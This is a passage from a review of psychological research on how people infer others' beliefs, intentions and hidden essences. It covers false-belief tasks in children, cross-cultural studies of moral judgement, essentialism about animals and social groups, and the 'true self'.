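The theorem also covers only behaviour. The four descriptions imply different processes in the man's head, so studying his brain might help to tell them apart. Researchers would still have to decide which process counts as wanting something and which as a mistake in pursuing it.

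### The assumptions people bring

People nevertheless reach confident answers, and often the same ones, because they combine the behaviour they see with prior assumptions. The models above assume that β is positive, that longer routes are less desirable, that people believe what they see and that goals usually last for a while. The experimenters also supplied some assumptions by telling participants that the aliens were intelligent and marking the places they might be going. In ordinary life, people have to supply these assumptions themselves.

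Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what someone wants or how they plan that observations alone cannot justify. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. One possible source is the observer's own mind. Baker and colleagues note that their maze results are consistent with observers either having a theory that agents are rational or using their own planning to simulate what someone else would do. In the second case, an observer assumes that other people plan much as she does.

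Shared assumptions can still be wrong. Baker and colleagues (2017) suggest that people may plan well when they walk towards food, so observers who assume rationality understand them correctly, but that observers may also assume it in situations where people plan badly. Suppose a man pays for a gym membership every month and never goes. One friend concludes that he doesn't care about being fit, and another that he cares but is weak-willed. Both explanations fit his record. If he says he wishes he went, most people will agree with the second friend. But his statement is also behavior, and it is evidence only if we already assume that people usually mean what they say about their own wishes.

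## Beliefs and experiences attributed to others

A belief is a state of mind that can be false and still guide what someone does. Suppose a man clears a table and throws away a bag containing a colleague's lunch. As Woo (2022) points out in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, this could be cruel if he knew what was in the bag, or an honest mistake if he believed it was empty. Onlookers may see the same movements either way, so they have to infer what he believed.

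The man's goal is to have a clear table, while his beliefs are about how things already are. Unlike a belief, knowledge cannot be false, so he can know that the bag is empty only if it is. If he were ignorant, he would have no view about what was in the bag. He might throw it away, open it or ask somebody, so an observer could predict little from his ignorance alone, but could predict one particular mistake from a false belief.

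The teleological stance is enough to predict what people with true beliefs will do, so psychologists use false beliefs to test whether a child considers what a person thinks. They call the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states "theory of mind". The food-truck experiment showed that adults have it, but psychologists have argued for more than forty years about when children acquire it.

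### Where will Maxi look?

In the standard false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look when he returns. Five-year-olds often say the cupboard, while three-year-olds typically say the drawer, where the chocolate is.

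Wellman, Cross and Watson's *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001) pooled 178 studies that used this task or similar ones. At two and a half, children gave wrong answers to more than 80 per cent of the questions about another person's belief. At 44 months they were right half the time, and the odds of a correct answer were multiplied by 2.94 with each year of age, which implies 75 per cent correct at 56 months (2.94 / 3.94). Children under about three and a half did worse than chance, so they were not guessing.

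Children's answers did not depend on whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look or what he would think, or on whether Maxi was a doll or a real person. Children also made the same mistake about their own past beliefs. In one version, a child says that a crayon box contains crayons, opens it and finds sweets. When asked what they had thought was inside before opening it, young children tend to say sweets. Wellman and colleagues found that children were about equally good at judging their own past beliefs and other people's, though two newer meta-analyses by Sobel suggest that the comparison depends more on age than the earlier data showed.

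Children did better if someone moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, if they helped move it, if the story drew attention to what Maxi thought, or if the chocolate was gone by the time they were asked the question. Each change roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, but helped older and younger children about equally.

### Tests that infants can take

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that children understand false beliefs much earlier. Zimmer (2025) describes the experiment in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Fifteen-month-olds watched a person hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without the person seeing. When the person had a false belief about the toy's location, infants looked longer if she reached into the box that held the toy than if she reached into the box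 where she should have thought it was.

Infants could do this without any idea of belief. They might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, or that people who missed something tend to make mistakes. Victoria Southgate and two colleagues tried to improve on the test in 2007 by measuring where two-year-olds looked before a person acted. A woman sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box, and watched a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes. While she was looking away, the puppet removed the ball from the scene, so that its real location would not attract the children's attention. When she turned back, most children looked first at the window above the box where she should have expected to find the ball.

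The woman saw the puppet move the ball from the first box to the second in one condition but not in the other. The correct window therefore differed between the conditions, so children could not have succeeded by always looking at the ball's last box. The rule that people look for things where they last saw them still predicts the correct window in both. The result also came from only 20 children, because the researchers excluded those who had not looked at the correct window in a warm-up trial where the woman knew where the ball was.

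In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, repeated the study with 160 two-year-olds. Of the 49 who met the criteria, 22 looked to the correct side, about what chance would produce. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had already failed twice to find the effect in young children, though they found it in adults. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first to the side that matched a person's false belief.

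These failures are hard to interpret because only 54 per cent of the children in the replication passed the warm-up trial, even though it did not require them to think about a false belief. Kampis and colleagues suspect that some of the children who passed in 2007 had looked at the right window by chance. They conclude that the experiment can no longer serve as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs, but that its failure does not show that two-year-olds lack this understanding. The failure also does not invalidate positive results from versions used with apes.

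Some attempts to replicate Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment have also failed. Zimmer cites two, along with a 2019 meta-analysis that found signs that journals had favoured small studies with large effects. In that analysis, looking-time tests like Onishi and Baillargeon's succeeded more often than other tests, so the case for early understanding now depends more on them.

### Knowledge and ignorance in ManyBabies 2

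A large group of laboratories, including researchers who had obtained the original effects and others who had failed to, then tested whether people's eye movements differ when they watch an agent who knows something and one who doesn't. They wanted to answer this simpler question before testing false beliefs again. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this project, ManyBabies 2, which tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months.

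The participants watched films of a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse ran through a forked tunnel and hid in a box at one of its two exits, and the bear followed it. After four such films, the participants saw one in which the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other while the bear was either watching or away. The bear then entered the tunnel and the picture froze for four seconds. Participants who kept track of what the bear knew should have looked more at the exit near the mouse if the bear had seen it move than if the bear had been away. The table shows looking at the exit near the mouse as a share of all looking at the two exits, calculated from the project's statistical model.

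| | Bear saw where the mouse went | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted, but toddlers did the opposite, and the data were about 21 times more likely under a model in which the bear's knowledge made a difference than under one in which it didn't. The toddlers' first glances gave only weak evidence of a difference.

Nobody has a good explanation yet. The toddlers could predict the chase, since they looked to the correct exit in the earlier films, but they may have lost track in the longer test films. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults who could see the bear watching often looked back and forth between the two animals, but toddlers mostly watched the mouse. They may also have been losing interest in a bear that once again knew where to go. The researchers also suggest that toddlers understood that the bear was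 ignorant, and watched the mouse's box because they expected the mouse to give the bear a signal. The study offers no direct evidence for this.

The adults' result is a little odd too. A bear that saw only the mouse entering the tunnel has no reason to prefer either exit, yet adults looked more at the wrong one. They may have assumed that anyone who doesn't know the right exit will choose the wrong one.

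### A missing concept or a hard test

On the competence reading, three-year-olds fail the standard task because they do not yet have the concept of a belief that can misrepresent the world. On the performance reading, they have the concept, but the task also requires them to follow a story, remember where things were and resist saying where the chocolate really is.

Wellman and colleagues favour the first reading. If young children failed only because the task was too demanding, easier versions should have helped them more than they helped older children, and they did not. Children also make mistakes about the crayon box, where there is no story to follow, which counts against the idea that they only lose track of Maxi's story. But every version asks a child to answer a question about a false belief while knowing the truth, and if this is the hard part, comparing versions will not reveal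 it.

Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate association between success on false-belief tasks and executive function, the abilities people use to control their attention and hold back a response. Both the performance reading and the view that children need these abilities to acquire the concept predict this association.

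Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) take a middle position. They think infants and toddlers first understand beliefs in a practical way, by responding appropriately to a misinformed person they are interacting with, and can judge from the outside that the person is wrong only once they reach preschool age. Children seem to keep track of what a partner has experienced. In a study described in *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, an adult excitedly asked for one of three toys, and 12-month-olds gave her the one she had not seen before, though all three were familiar to them. This only requires telling what is new to someone from what is old, not understanding that beliefs can be false. Interactive tests of false belief have had mixed results, so Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) ran another, reported in *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief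 task*.

Even children who pass the standard task may not understand false belief. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, psychologists at Arizona State University argue that children acquire the concept only at six or seven, and before that reason from what a person has been able to see. A child who thinks "Maxi didn't see, so he doesn't know, so he'll go to the wrong place" will answer correctly, because with two places there is only one wrong place. Adding a third, empty place would help identify the children who attribute a false belief to Maxi, because they should still choose the cupboard, while those who only expect a mistake could choose either wrong place.

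There is therefore reasonably good evidence that toddlers notice what others have and haven't experienced, but weak evidence that they represent false beliefs. Four-year-olds reliably pass the standard false-belief task, but how they do it is less certain.

### When children pass in different societies

In 2005, Tara Callaghan and her colleagues gave the same false-belief task to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand. In all five places, children began to pass at around age five. But Mayer and Träuble (2013) tested more than 300 children in Samoa and report in *Synchrony in the onset of mental state understanding across cultures* that most did not pass until they were eight, and that a third of those aged 10 to 13 still failed. A second study with a different translation of the task supported this finding, so one badly chosen word is unlikely to explain it.

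The third of Samoan 12-year-olds who fail the false-belief task probably do understand that people can be mistaken. They may find it strange for an adult to ask what somebody else will do, or they may answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant. If so, the task can also underestimate what children elsewhere understand. Smaller differences between communities are common. Wellman and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were more than twice as high in Australia as in the United States, and about one and a half times as high in the United States as in Japan. David Liu and colleagues (2008) found that Chinese and North American children develop similarly, but that the timing differed by two years or more between some communities.

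Clark Barrett and colleagues (2013) measured young children's looking behaviour instead of asking them direct questions. They tested children in Salar (China), Shuar/Colono (Ecuador) and Yasawan (Fiji) communities, and found results comparable with those from Western children. This suggests that whatever these tests measure is widespread, but tests of this kind have a poor record of replication.

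### How adults divide up the mind

Belief is only one of the states people attribute to each other. Kara Weisman and colleagues (2021) studied how people group these states. They asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu simple questions about humans, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. If people who say a creature can remember also tend to say it can think, but not necessarily that it feels hunger, they probably treat remembering and thinking as one kind of ability and hunger as another.

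In all five countries, both adults and children separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations. They differed over whether social and emotional abilities, such as love, belonged with the body, with the mind or in a third group.

The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey (2008) described a doctrine, common in Pacific societies, that nobody can know what other people think or feel. People who say this still assume that others have thoughts and feelings, so they accept the latent variables and deny only that anyone can infer them. They may not even mean that inference is impossible. Rupert Stasch, who worked among the Korowai of West Papua, argued that such statements are partly about authority, meaning that nobody has the right to speak for someone else's mind. A child who grows up with this rule might well hesitate when a researcher asks what Maxi thinks.

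### Experience and moral concern

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) examined how the minds people attribute to others relate to moral judgement. In an online survey, about 2,000 people compared pairs drawn from thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a robot, a man in a persistent vegetative state and God. They judged, for example, which was more able to feel pain or to plan. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in their answers. "Experience" covered states such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency" covered abilities such as self-control, memory and planning. People rated God high in agency but low in experience, and the baby the other way round.

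They also said which character it would pain them more to harm, and which would deserve more punishment for causing a death. Reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with its experience (0.85) and only weakly with its agency (0.26), while deserved punishment correlated weakly with experience (0.22) and strongly with agency (0.82). So people seem to protect beings they think can feel and hold responsible those they think can plan.

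However, these are correlations across only thirteen characters, and the causation could run the other way. Loving dogs, for example, may lead someone to credit them with richer feelings. A better test would describe an unfamiliar creature that behaves the same way in two stories but feels pain in only one, and ask people how bad it would be to injure it.

### Intention and outcome

Fiery Cushman (2008) ran a test of this kind for beliefs and desires. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding a piece of metal her partner is holding. Her action is the same in every version, but Cushman varied whether she believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. When people judged how wrong or permissible her action was, they relied mostly on her state of mind, especially on whether she believed she would cause harm. When they judged how much blame or punishment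 she deserved, they also gave considerable weight to whether her partner was hurt. Their moral judgements therefore depended on her state of mind, a latent variable they could not have observed in her movements.

Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared how much intention affects moral judgments in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and two were Western, in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. The 322 participants judged people who did something harmful or forbidden, such as taking another person's bag or poisoning a water supply, either on purpose or by accident. Intention affected judgments in every society, but the size of the effect varied greatly. It was largest in the two Western groups and among the smallest on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. It also varied with the offence, and in some groups participants judged poisoning the water to be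 about as bad by accident as on purpose.

One reply is that people everywhere may attribute intentions to others but give them different weight. Someone may condemn a poisoning they know was accidental because they think people who handle poison near a well have a duty to be careful, or that it is too dangerous for a community to excuse mistakes that could kill everyone. Many legal systems also punish careless acts. The study measured only how severely people judged an act, so it cannot show whether they failed to infer an intention or inferred it and disregarded it.

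Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the ability to represent intentions from the weight people give them. They worked on Yasawa, where custom discourages speculation about other people's thoughts. Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first had participants think about thoughts rather than actions, participants judged the failed attempts more harshly. A short exercise could hardly have given adults a concept they lacked, so they probably could already represent intentions but had given them less weight. The exercise may also have hinted at what the researchers wanted participants to consider, and the experiment does not show which judgement Yasawans would stand by in a real dispute.

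## Hidden essences of natural and social kinds

People suppose that all members of a kind share something hidden that lasts for life, unlike a belief, which belongs to one person and can change in a moment. Most people think a three-legged albino tiger that doesn't roar is still a tiger, although few could say what makes it one.

In *Psychological essentialism*, Medin and Ortony (1989) described people as believing that many things have essences, which are unseen properties that make a thing the kind of thing it is and cause its visible features. This claim is about how people think, so it can be true even if there are no essences. People seem to be wrong about the essences of animals. In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman (2025) notes that the members of a species have no inherent property that is identical in all of them. Species are distinguished by which populations interbreed.

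### Four parts of the belief

Psychologists divide essentialism up in different ways, but four beliefs recur in their lists:

- The members share an inner cause, even if nobody knows what it is. Medin and Ortony called this an essence "placeholder".
- The kind has sharp boundaries, so an animal is either a cat or a dog.
- Membership is fixed, whatever happens to a thing's appearance.
- Members inherit a potential, so a newborn cub is already set to become large and fierce.

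People can hold some of these beliefs about a kind without the others, so evidence for one belief is weak evidence for the rest. Gelman counts adolescents, cousins and gold among the categories that people essentialise, yet adolescence is temporary, being a cousin is a matter of degree, and gold doesn't inherit its properties from parents. Children aged six to eight who learn that a trait is inborn don't conclude that it can't change.

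### Raccoons that look like skunks

In the best-known test of fixed membership, Frank Keil (1989) told children about a raccoon that somebody altered step by step until it looked like a skunk, and asked what it was now. He told similar stories about artefacts. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated the average scores from Keil's graphs. A score of 1 means the child judged that the thing had become what it now looked like, and 3 means the child judged that it was still what it had been.

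| Average age | Living things | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Children of all ages thought that an altered artefact had become something else, but only the older ones clearly thought that an altered animal was still the same kind of animal. Even young children gave the essentialist answer when the change was just a costume, and said that a lion dressed as a tiger was still a lion.

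When Asplin repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, the difference between natural things and artefacts again grew with age, but the scores were far lower. Scores for familiar natural things were 1.02, 1.35 and 1.78, so even the adults leaned towards saying that the raccoon was now a skunk. Scores were higher when Asplin asked what kind of babies the animal would have (1.48, 1.73 and 2.27). Eight of the 45 participants consistently said that the animal had changed but would have babies of its original kind, so they used ancestry to predict its offspring but not to decide what to call it.

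### Removed insides and switched babies

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, thought Keil's task made young children look less capable than they are, because it forced them to choose between two names for something with a misleading appearance. They asked 31 four- and five-year-olds to imagine taking the blood and bones out of a dog, or taking off its fur, and asked whether it would still be a dog. Across seven such items, children said the thing would no longer be the same in 72 per cent of cases when it lost its insides, 35 per cent when it lost its outside, and only 12 per cent when it merely moved, for example when the dog stood up.

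This shows that children don't judge by appearances alone, but it is poor evidence that they believe in essences. The seven items included a book without its pages and a car without its motor, and children treated these much like the dog. A dog also changes more by losing all its blood and bones than by losing its fur.

The same paper has better evidence about inherited potential. Twenty-five children aged four and five heard about Edith, a newborn cow who grew up on a farm with pigs and never saw another cow. They nearly always said that Edith would moo, and 67 per cent of the time they said that animals like her would grow up with the bodily features of their own species, such as a cow's straight tail. To check that the children were not just reciting facts about cows, Gelman and Wellman asked other children about the newborn animals. These children said that the newborns had the bodily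 features only 40 per cent of the time, so children expected the features to develop later. The check does not work for mooing and other behaviour, because children attributed it to 87 per cent of the newborns.

Gelman and Wellman also told children about seeds, such as an apple seed planted in a flowerpot with flowers. Children averaging five years and one month gave the answer that matched the seed's origin for 6 out of 7 seeds. In a group nine months younger on average, seven children were nearly always right and five were nearly always wrong. Gelman and Wellman suspect that these five had not yet learned that seeds are young plants.

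### Causal laws without an essence

The philosopher Michael Strevens doubts that any of this requires a belief in essences. In *The essentialist aspect of naive theories* (2000), he argues that essentialism explains children's answers only because it implies that they believe in causal laws connecting a kind with its appearance and behaviour, and that these beliefs are enough by themselves. A child who believes that something about being a cow causes mooing will predict that Edith moos, even if she has no opinion about what that something is.

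Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, including Gelman and Medin, replied in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts* (2001) that Strevens needs some way to tell which laws count. Dodos were slow, naive and tasty, so hunters killed them all, but nobody thinks that being shot is part of being a dodo. People must have some idea of the right sort of cause, and for animals they expect it to be biological.

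Ahn and colleagues also pointed out that Strevens's laws could take any form. Under such laws, some tigers could have stripes because of their genes and others because of their diet, or stripes and fierceness could have unrelated causes. But people prefer categories in which a single hidden cause produces all the features. When experimenters reveal the causes of a shared feature, people group things by cause. If A causes B and B causes C, they treat A as most central to the category and C as least. These findings favour essentialism more clearly than the seed study does. Ahn and colleagues cite that study because nobody told the children what kind of seed it was, but describing it as "a seed that came from an apple" comes close to telling them.

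Another of Keil's results supports Strevens's view. Keil told children about an animal that looked and acted like a horse but turned out to have the insides and parents of a cow. Children started answering "cow" at a later age than they started answering "raccoon" in the other task, and they were less confident. If they thought an animal's essence was something inside it, the cow question should have been at least as easy. They may instead think that an animal stays the same kind for life, and have no view about where its essence is.

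Both accounts still include a latent variable, because an onlooker can't see that Edith is a cow in the sense that matters for her future and has to infer it from her origins. They differ on whether people also assume that some further hidden thing makes her a cow.

### Tea and swamp water

Barbara Malt (1994) compared which liquids people call water with how much H2O they think each contains. On average, people estimated that tea was 91 per cent H2O and swamp water 69 per cent, yet they were more willing to call swamp water "water". If people thought that H2O was the essence of water and sorted liquids by their essence, they would have been more willing to call tea "water".

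Ahn and colleagues replied that "water" can mean either the pure substance or a wider class that includes swamp water and fizzy water. Tea contains the pure substance but is not a kind of it, just as a building is not a kind of brick. This may be right, but it weakens the case for essentialism elsewhere. If the words people use don't always match the kinds they believe in, then we learn less from a child who calls the raccoon a raccoon.

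Independent evidence suggests that people use words for kinds in two senses. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes are filled with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Philosophers usually conclude that it isn't water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, found that most people use two criteria, one based on superficial features and one on deeper causes, so they count the liquid as water in one sense but not in the other. The weight people give each criterion may depend on training, since *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* reports that chemists and laypeople conceive of water differently. Asplin's adults may similarly have thought of the animal as a skunk in one sense and a raccoon in another.

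The two senses matter for working out what somebody wants. A thirsty hiker who asks for water would be happy with Putnam's liquid if it quenched thirst and did no harm, but a chemist who needs water for a reaction would not.

### Is the essence a purpose?

David Rose and Shaun Nichols (2019) accept that people believe in essences but think psychologists have misidentified them. In their view, when people fill in the placeholder at all, they fill it with a purpose rather than anything like DNA, so they think a bee is a bee because of what bees are for. Rose and Nichols ran new versions of the classic experiments, in which they changed an animal's surface or insides or asked about its offspring, and found that people's judgements depended on whether the animal's purpose had changed.

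However, people might treat an animal's purpose as a clue to its insides. If an altered bee still does what bees are for, it probably still has whatever is inside bees that makes them behave that way. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell people that every gene and organ is unchanged and that only the purpose is different. If people still said that the animal was no longer a bee, they would not be using its purpose as a clue to its insides.

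### How generic statements spread essentialism

People also essentialise groups of people, and children seem to learn from language which groups to treat this way. Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek (2012) showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies, who varied in sex, race and age. Some participants heard generic statements, which are about a kind as a whole, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others heard the same facts about one Zarpie at a time. Those who heard generics were more likely to think that Zarpies' traits were inborn and that all Zarpies shared them. In another experiment, the researchers led parents to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies, and these parents then used more generics when talking to their children, so parents can pass on such beliefs without stating them.

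Gelman stresses that children learn from generics where to apply essentialism, but that generics don't create it. Generics are also hard to refute, because a single Zarpie who likes ladybugs doesn't make "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" false.

The content of the generic matters too. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* describes children who learned about another invented kind. By age six, children who had heard biological generics about the kind assumed that membership was inherited, while those who had heard cultural generics assumed that it came from upbringing. Younger children assumed upbringing. Children can evidently think of a group as a real kind with causes behind it and still think that society made it.

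### Animals across cultures

Essentialism about animals looks much the same wherever researchers have tested it. *Constraints on conceptual development* (Astuti, Solomon and colleagues, 2004) studied children and adults in a Vezo fishing village in Madagascar, and found that the adults' concept of a species converged with that of adults elsewhere and emerged early.

What people say about inheritance varies more than how they reason about it. In *Weaving together culture and cognition* (2007), Astuti discusses Vezo adults' accounts of how babies come to resemble people other than their birth parents. The Zafimaniry of eastern Madagascar also hold explicit beliefs about how people get their traits that differ from Western ones. But in *Zafimaniry* (2001), Bloch, Solomon and Carey told adults about a baby adopted at birth, and the adults expected him to take after his birth parents in body and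 his adoptive parents in beliefs. Cristina Moya and her colleagues (2015) found the same basic division in Peru, Fiji and the United States, but only the Americans thought parents have a large influence on the children they raise.

Religious ideas can override the belief that a thing's kind is fixed. Walker (1992), in *Supernatural beliefs, natural kinds, and conceptual structure*, told 76 Yoruba adults in Nigeria about a family who needed to sacrifice a chicken to cure a sick child. The mother took a young turkey, clipped its feathers and whitened them with chalk, and the child recovered. Some people said the bird had been a chicken, because the gods had accepted it. Stories about rituals like this one accounted for 97 per cent of all judgements that a thing had changed its kind. Even in these stories, such judgements were a minority, at 14 to 20 per cent for the turkey, depending on the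 group. Some of these people may have meant only that the turkey counted as a chicken for the sacrifice.

### Gender, race and caste

Beliefs about social groups are much less uniform. The table summarises studies that Gelman reviews.

| Category | Early childhood | Later differences |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Essentialist answers by four or five | Broadly similar across societies |
| Gender | Strong in both rural and urban US communities | Weakens with age in the urban communities but not in the rural ones |
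| Race | Weak in the same US communities | Strengthens with age in the rural community and in Massachusetts, but not in the urban one or in Hawaii; weakens with age in Israel |
| Caste | No link to how much caste matters to a child's identity | From middle school, stronger in those to whom caste matters more; among adults, stronger in Brahmins than in Dalits |

Essentialism can appear without adults teaching it. Vezo children tended to treat the difference between Vezo and Karany people as inborn, although adults explained it by what people do for a living and what they believe. But the same children mostly did not essentialise the difference between Vezo and a third group, the Masikoro. Children seem ready to essentialise groups, and something in their surroundings affects which ones.

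Essentialist beliefs can also vary with a child's own family history. Peretz-Lange and Kaebnick (2025) asked children aged four to eight whether a child brought up by another family would resemble the birth parents or the adoptive ones. Traditionally conceived children were three times as likely to give the essentialist answer as children who were adopted or conceived with a donor. The gap grew with age. It isn't clear whether the children's answers reflected what they had learned from experience or what they wanted to believe about their own families.

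Most comparisons so far cover two or three countries. Weisman, Ghossainy and colleagues (2024) have published a plan to interview children in 39 cultural and religious groups across 17 countries. The interviews include questions about whether children essentialise religion, gender and wealth, and should show whether the differences in the table follow a general pattern.

### Preferring the natural version

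All of this is about what people believe exists rather than what they value, but Paul Rozin and his colleagues (2004) studied a preference. They asked American students and adults about natural and artificial versions of foods and medicines. Most people preferred the natural version, especially of foods, and the main reason they gave was health. But most of those people still preferred it when told the two versions were equally healthy, and a majority did even when told they were chemically identical.

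If the two versions are chemically identical, the preference can't be for a hidden ingredient. They differ only in how they came about, so the preference is similar to wanting an original rather than a perfect copy. In later work, Rozin argued that people judge how natural something is more by what has been done to it than by what it contains. Still, some participants may have doubted that the versions were really identical, or believed that a plant passes on something that chemical analysis can't detect. The studies also only asked people which version they preferred, so they don't show how much people would give up to have the natural one.

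Food may be a special case. In *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), 189 children and adults judged whether foods, natural kinds and artefacts stayed the same after a transformation, and their judgements about foods differed from those about other things. A preference for natural vanilla is therefore weak evidence that people value the essences of things other than food, such as tigers.

### Genetic explanations and attitudes

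A genetic explanation changes what people believe is the hidden cause of a trait, but not the trait itself. Gelman cites evidence from Dar-Nimrod and Heine (2011) that when people learn that a trait has a genetic cause, they tend to see it as unchangeable, to see those who have it as a uniform and separate group, and to find it more natural and so more morally acceptable. *Illusory Essences* describes a tendency to assume that single genes determine inherited differences.

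Essentialist beliefs about race often go with more prejudice, but such beliefs can reduce prejudice about body weight or same-sex attraction. Peretz-Lange (2021) suggests that the effect depends on which explanation the essence replaces. If people would otherwise have blamed a group's poverty on discrimination, believing in an essence instead makes the poverty look like the group's own fault. If they would otherwise have thought that someone chose to be fat or gay, the belief removes the blame.

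Whether essentialism is linked to prejudice also depends on what people believe the essence controls. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* found that Black participants distinguished between biology fixing white people's bodily features and biology fixing their behaviour. Only the belief about behaviour predicted prejudice.

These findings show that attitudes respond to hidden causes, but not that people value essences for their own sake. Someone who becomes kinder to fat people after reading about genes may care whether those people had a choice. An experimenter could test this by describing two traits equally beyond a person's control, one caused by genes and the other by an accident in infancy. If attitudes still differed, blame would not be the whole explanation.

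### Valuing an essence that does not exist

When someone values an essence, what the value refers to depends on what that essence actually is. A woman who wants a gold ring wants it to be made of whatever makes gold gold. She may know no chemistry, but every gold atom has 79 protons, and this causes many of the properties she knows gold to have. Her concept of gold had only a placeholder for that cause, so she can learn about protons without changing what she wants.

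The match is looser for tigers. A conservationist may want tigers to survive and imagine an inner nature that every tiger has and no lion has. Nothing fits that description, but tigers share ancestors, breed with one another and have similar genomes, which together explain most of what she expected the essence to explain. It is reasonable to say that her wish is about the population with these features. But suppose a small group of tigers will die out unless someone crosses it with tigers from elsewhere. She may have assumed there was a definite answer to whether the descendants would be the same kind of tiger. Without an essence to decide it, she has to work out whether she cares most about their ancestry, their appearance or the way they live.

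A father may want his daughter to marry within their caste to keep its blood pure. Caste exists as a social institution, but it has no inner property of the kind he wants to protect. He may not notice this, because his expectations about people of other castes often come true. Gelman describes how customs can make groups look more distinct, which seems to confirm that they differ by nature and encourages more of the same customs. If he values purity of blood, his value refers to nothing, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. He may also want his neighbours' approval or the survival of family traditions, which do exist. One way to find out which of these matters to him is to ask whether he would still object to a marriage outside the caste if he came to believe that caste leaves no trace in the body.

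People can care about belonging to a group without believing it has an essence. Vezo adults think people are Vezo because of how they live, so a Vezo man who wants his children to be Vezo wants them to learn to fish and sail.

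## The true self and remaining the same person

People seem to suppose that each person, like each kind, has an essence. Psychologists call this essence the true self, the part of a person that others regard as who that person really is. When a woman says that her husband "isn't the same person" since his illness, she may mean that his true self is gone, that he has changed a lot, or even that the man she married no longer exists.

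These are three different claims. The first is about whether what he does now expresses who he really is. The second is about how similar he is to his old self. The third is about numerical identity, whether he is the same individual as before. A man who loses his memory is presumably still the same individual, though less like his old self, and his kindness may still seem to express who he is. A thief who reforms is also the same individual and has changed a great deal, but many people would say he has finally become himself. If a brain injury makes a kind man cruel, he may have changed just as much, but people tend to say he is no longer himself.

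The standard example of brain injury is Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose skull was pierced by an iron rod in 1848. He had been mild and responsible but became foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage".

### Moral traits and memories

Philosophers since John Locke have often tied personal identity to memory. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) compared memory with other parts of the mind in five experiments with American adults. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who has a brain transplant after an accident. In one version he recovers fully, and in each of the others he loses either his desires, his ability to recognise objects, his moral conscience or his memories of his life. Participants rated how far they disagreed that the recipient was "still Jim".

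In the second experiment, 209 people judged how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In the third, 318 people imagined a soul moving to a new body and judged which traits would go with it. The table shows average ratings, where higher numbers mean the trait matters more.

| Part of the mind | Not still Jim (1–7) | Change after a pill (0–100) | Moves with the soul (1–7) |
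|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.8 | 61 | 4.7 |
| Memory | 3.7 | 39 | 4.2 |
| Desires | 3.7 | 40 | 4.1 |
| Perception | 2.7 | 38 | 2.4 |

When Jim recovered fully, the first rating was 2.3. The scale's midpoint was 4, so only the loss of his conscience led people, on average, to deny that he was still Jim.

In the fourth experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten others, which included intelligence and humour. In the fifth, 79 people answered questions about an old friend they hadn't seen for 40 years, and moral changes again had the largest effect.

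Some memories mattered much more than others. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53 in the pill experiment, while losing memories of commuting scored 22. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, higher than all but two of the twelve moral traits, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter because they connect us to other people. But if so, relationships may matter most, and moral traits may score highly because they affect relationships.

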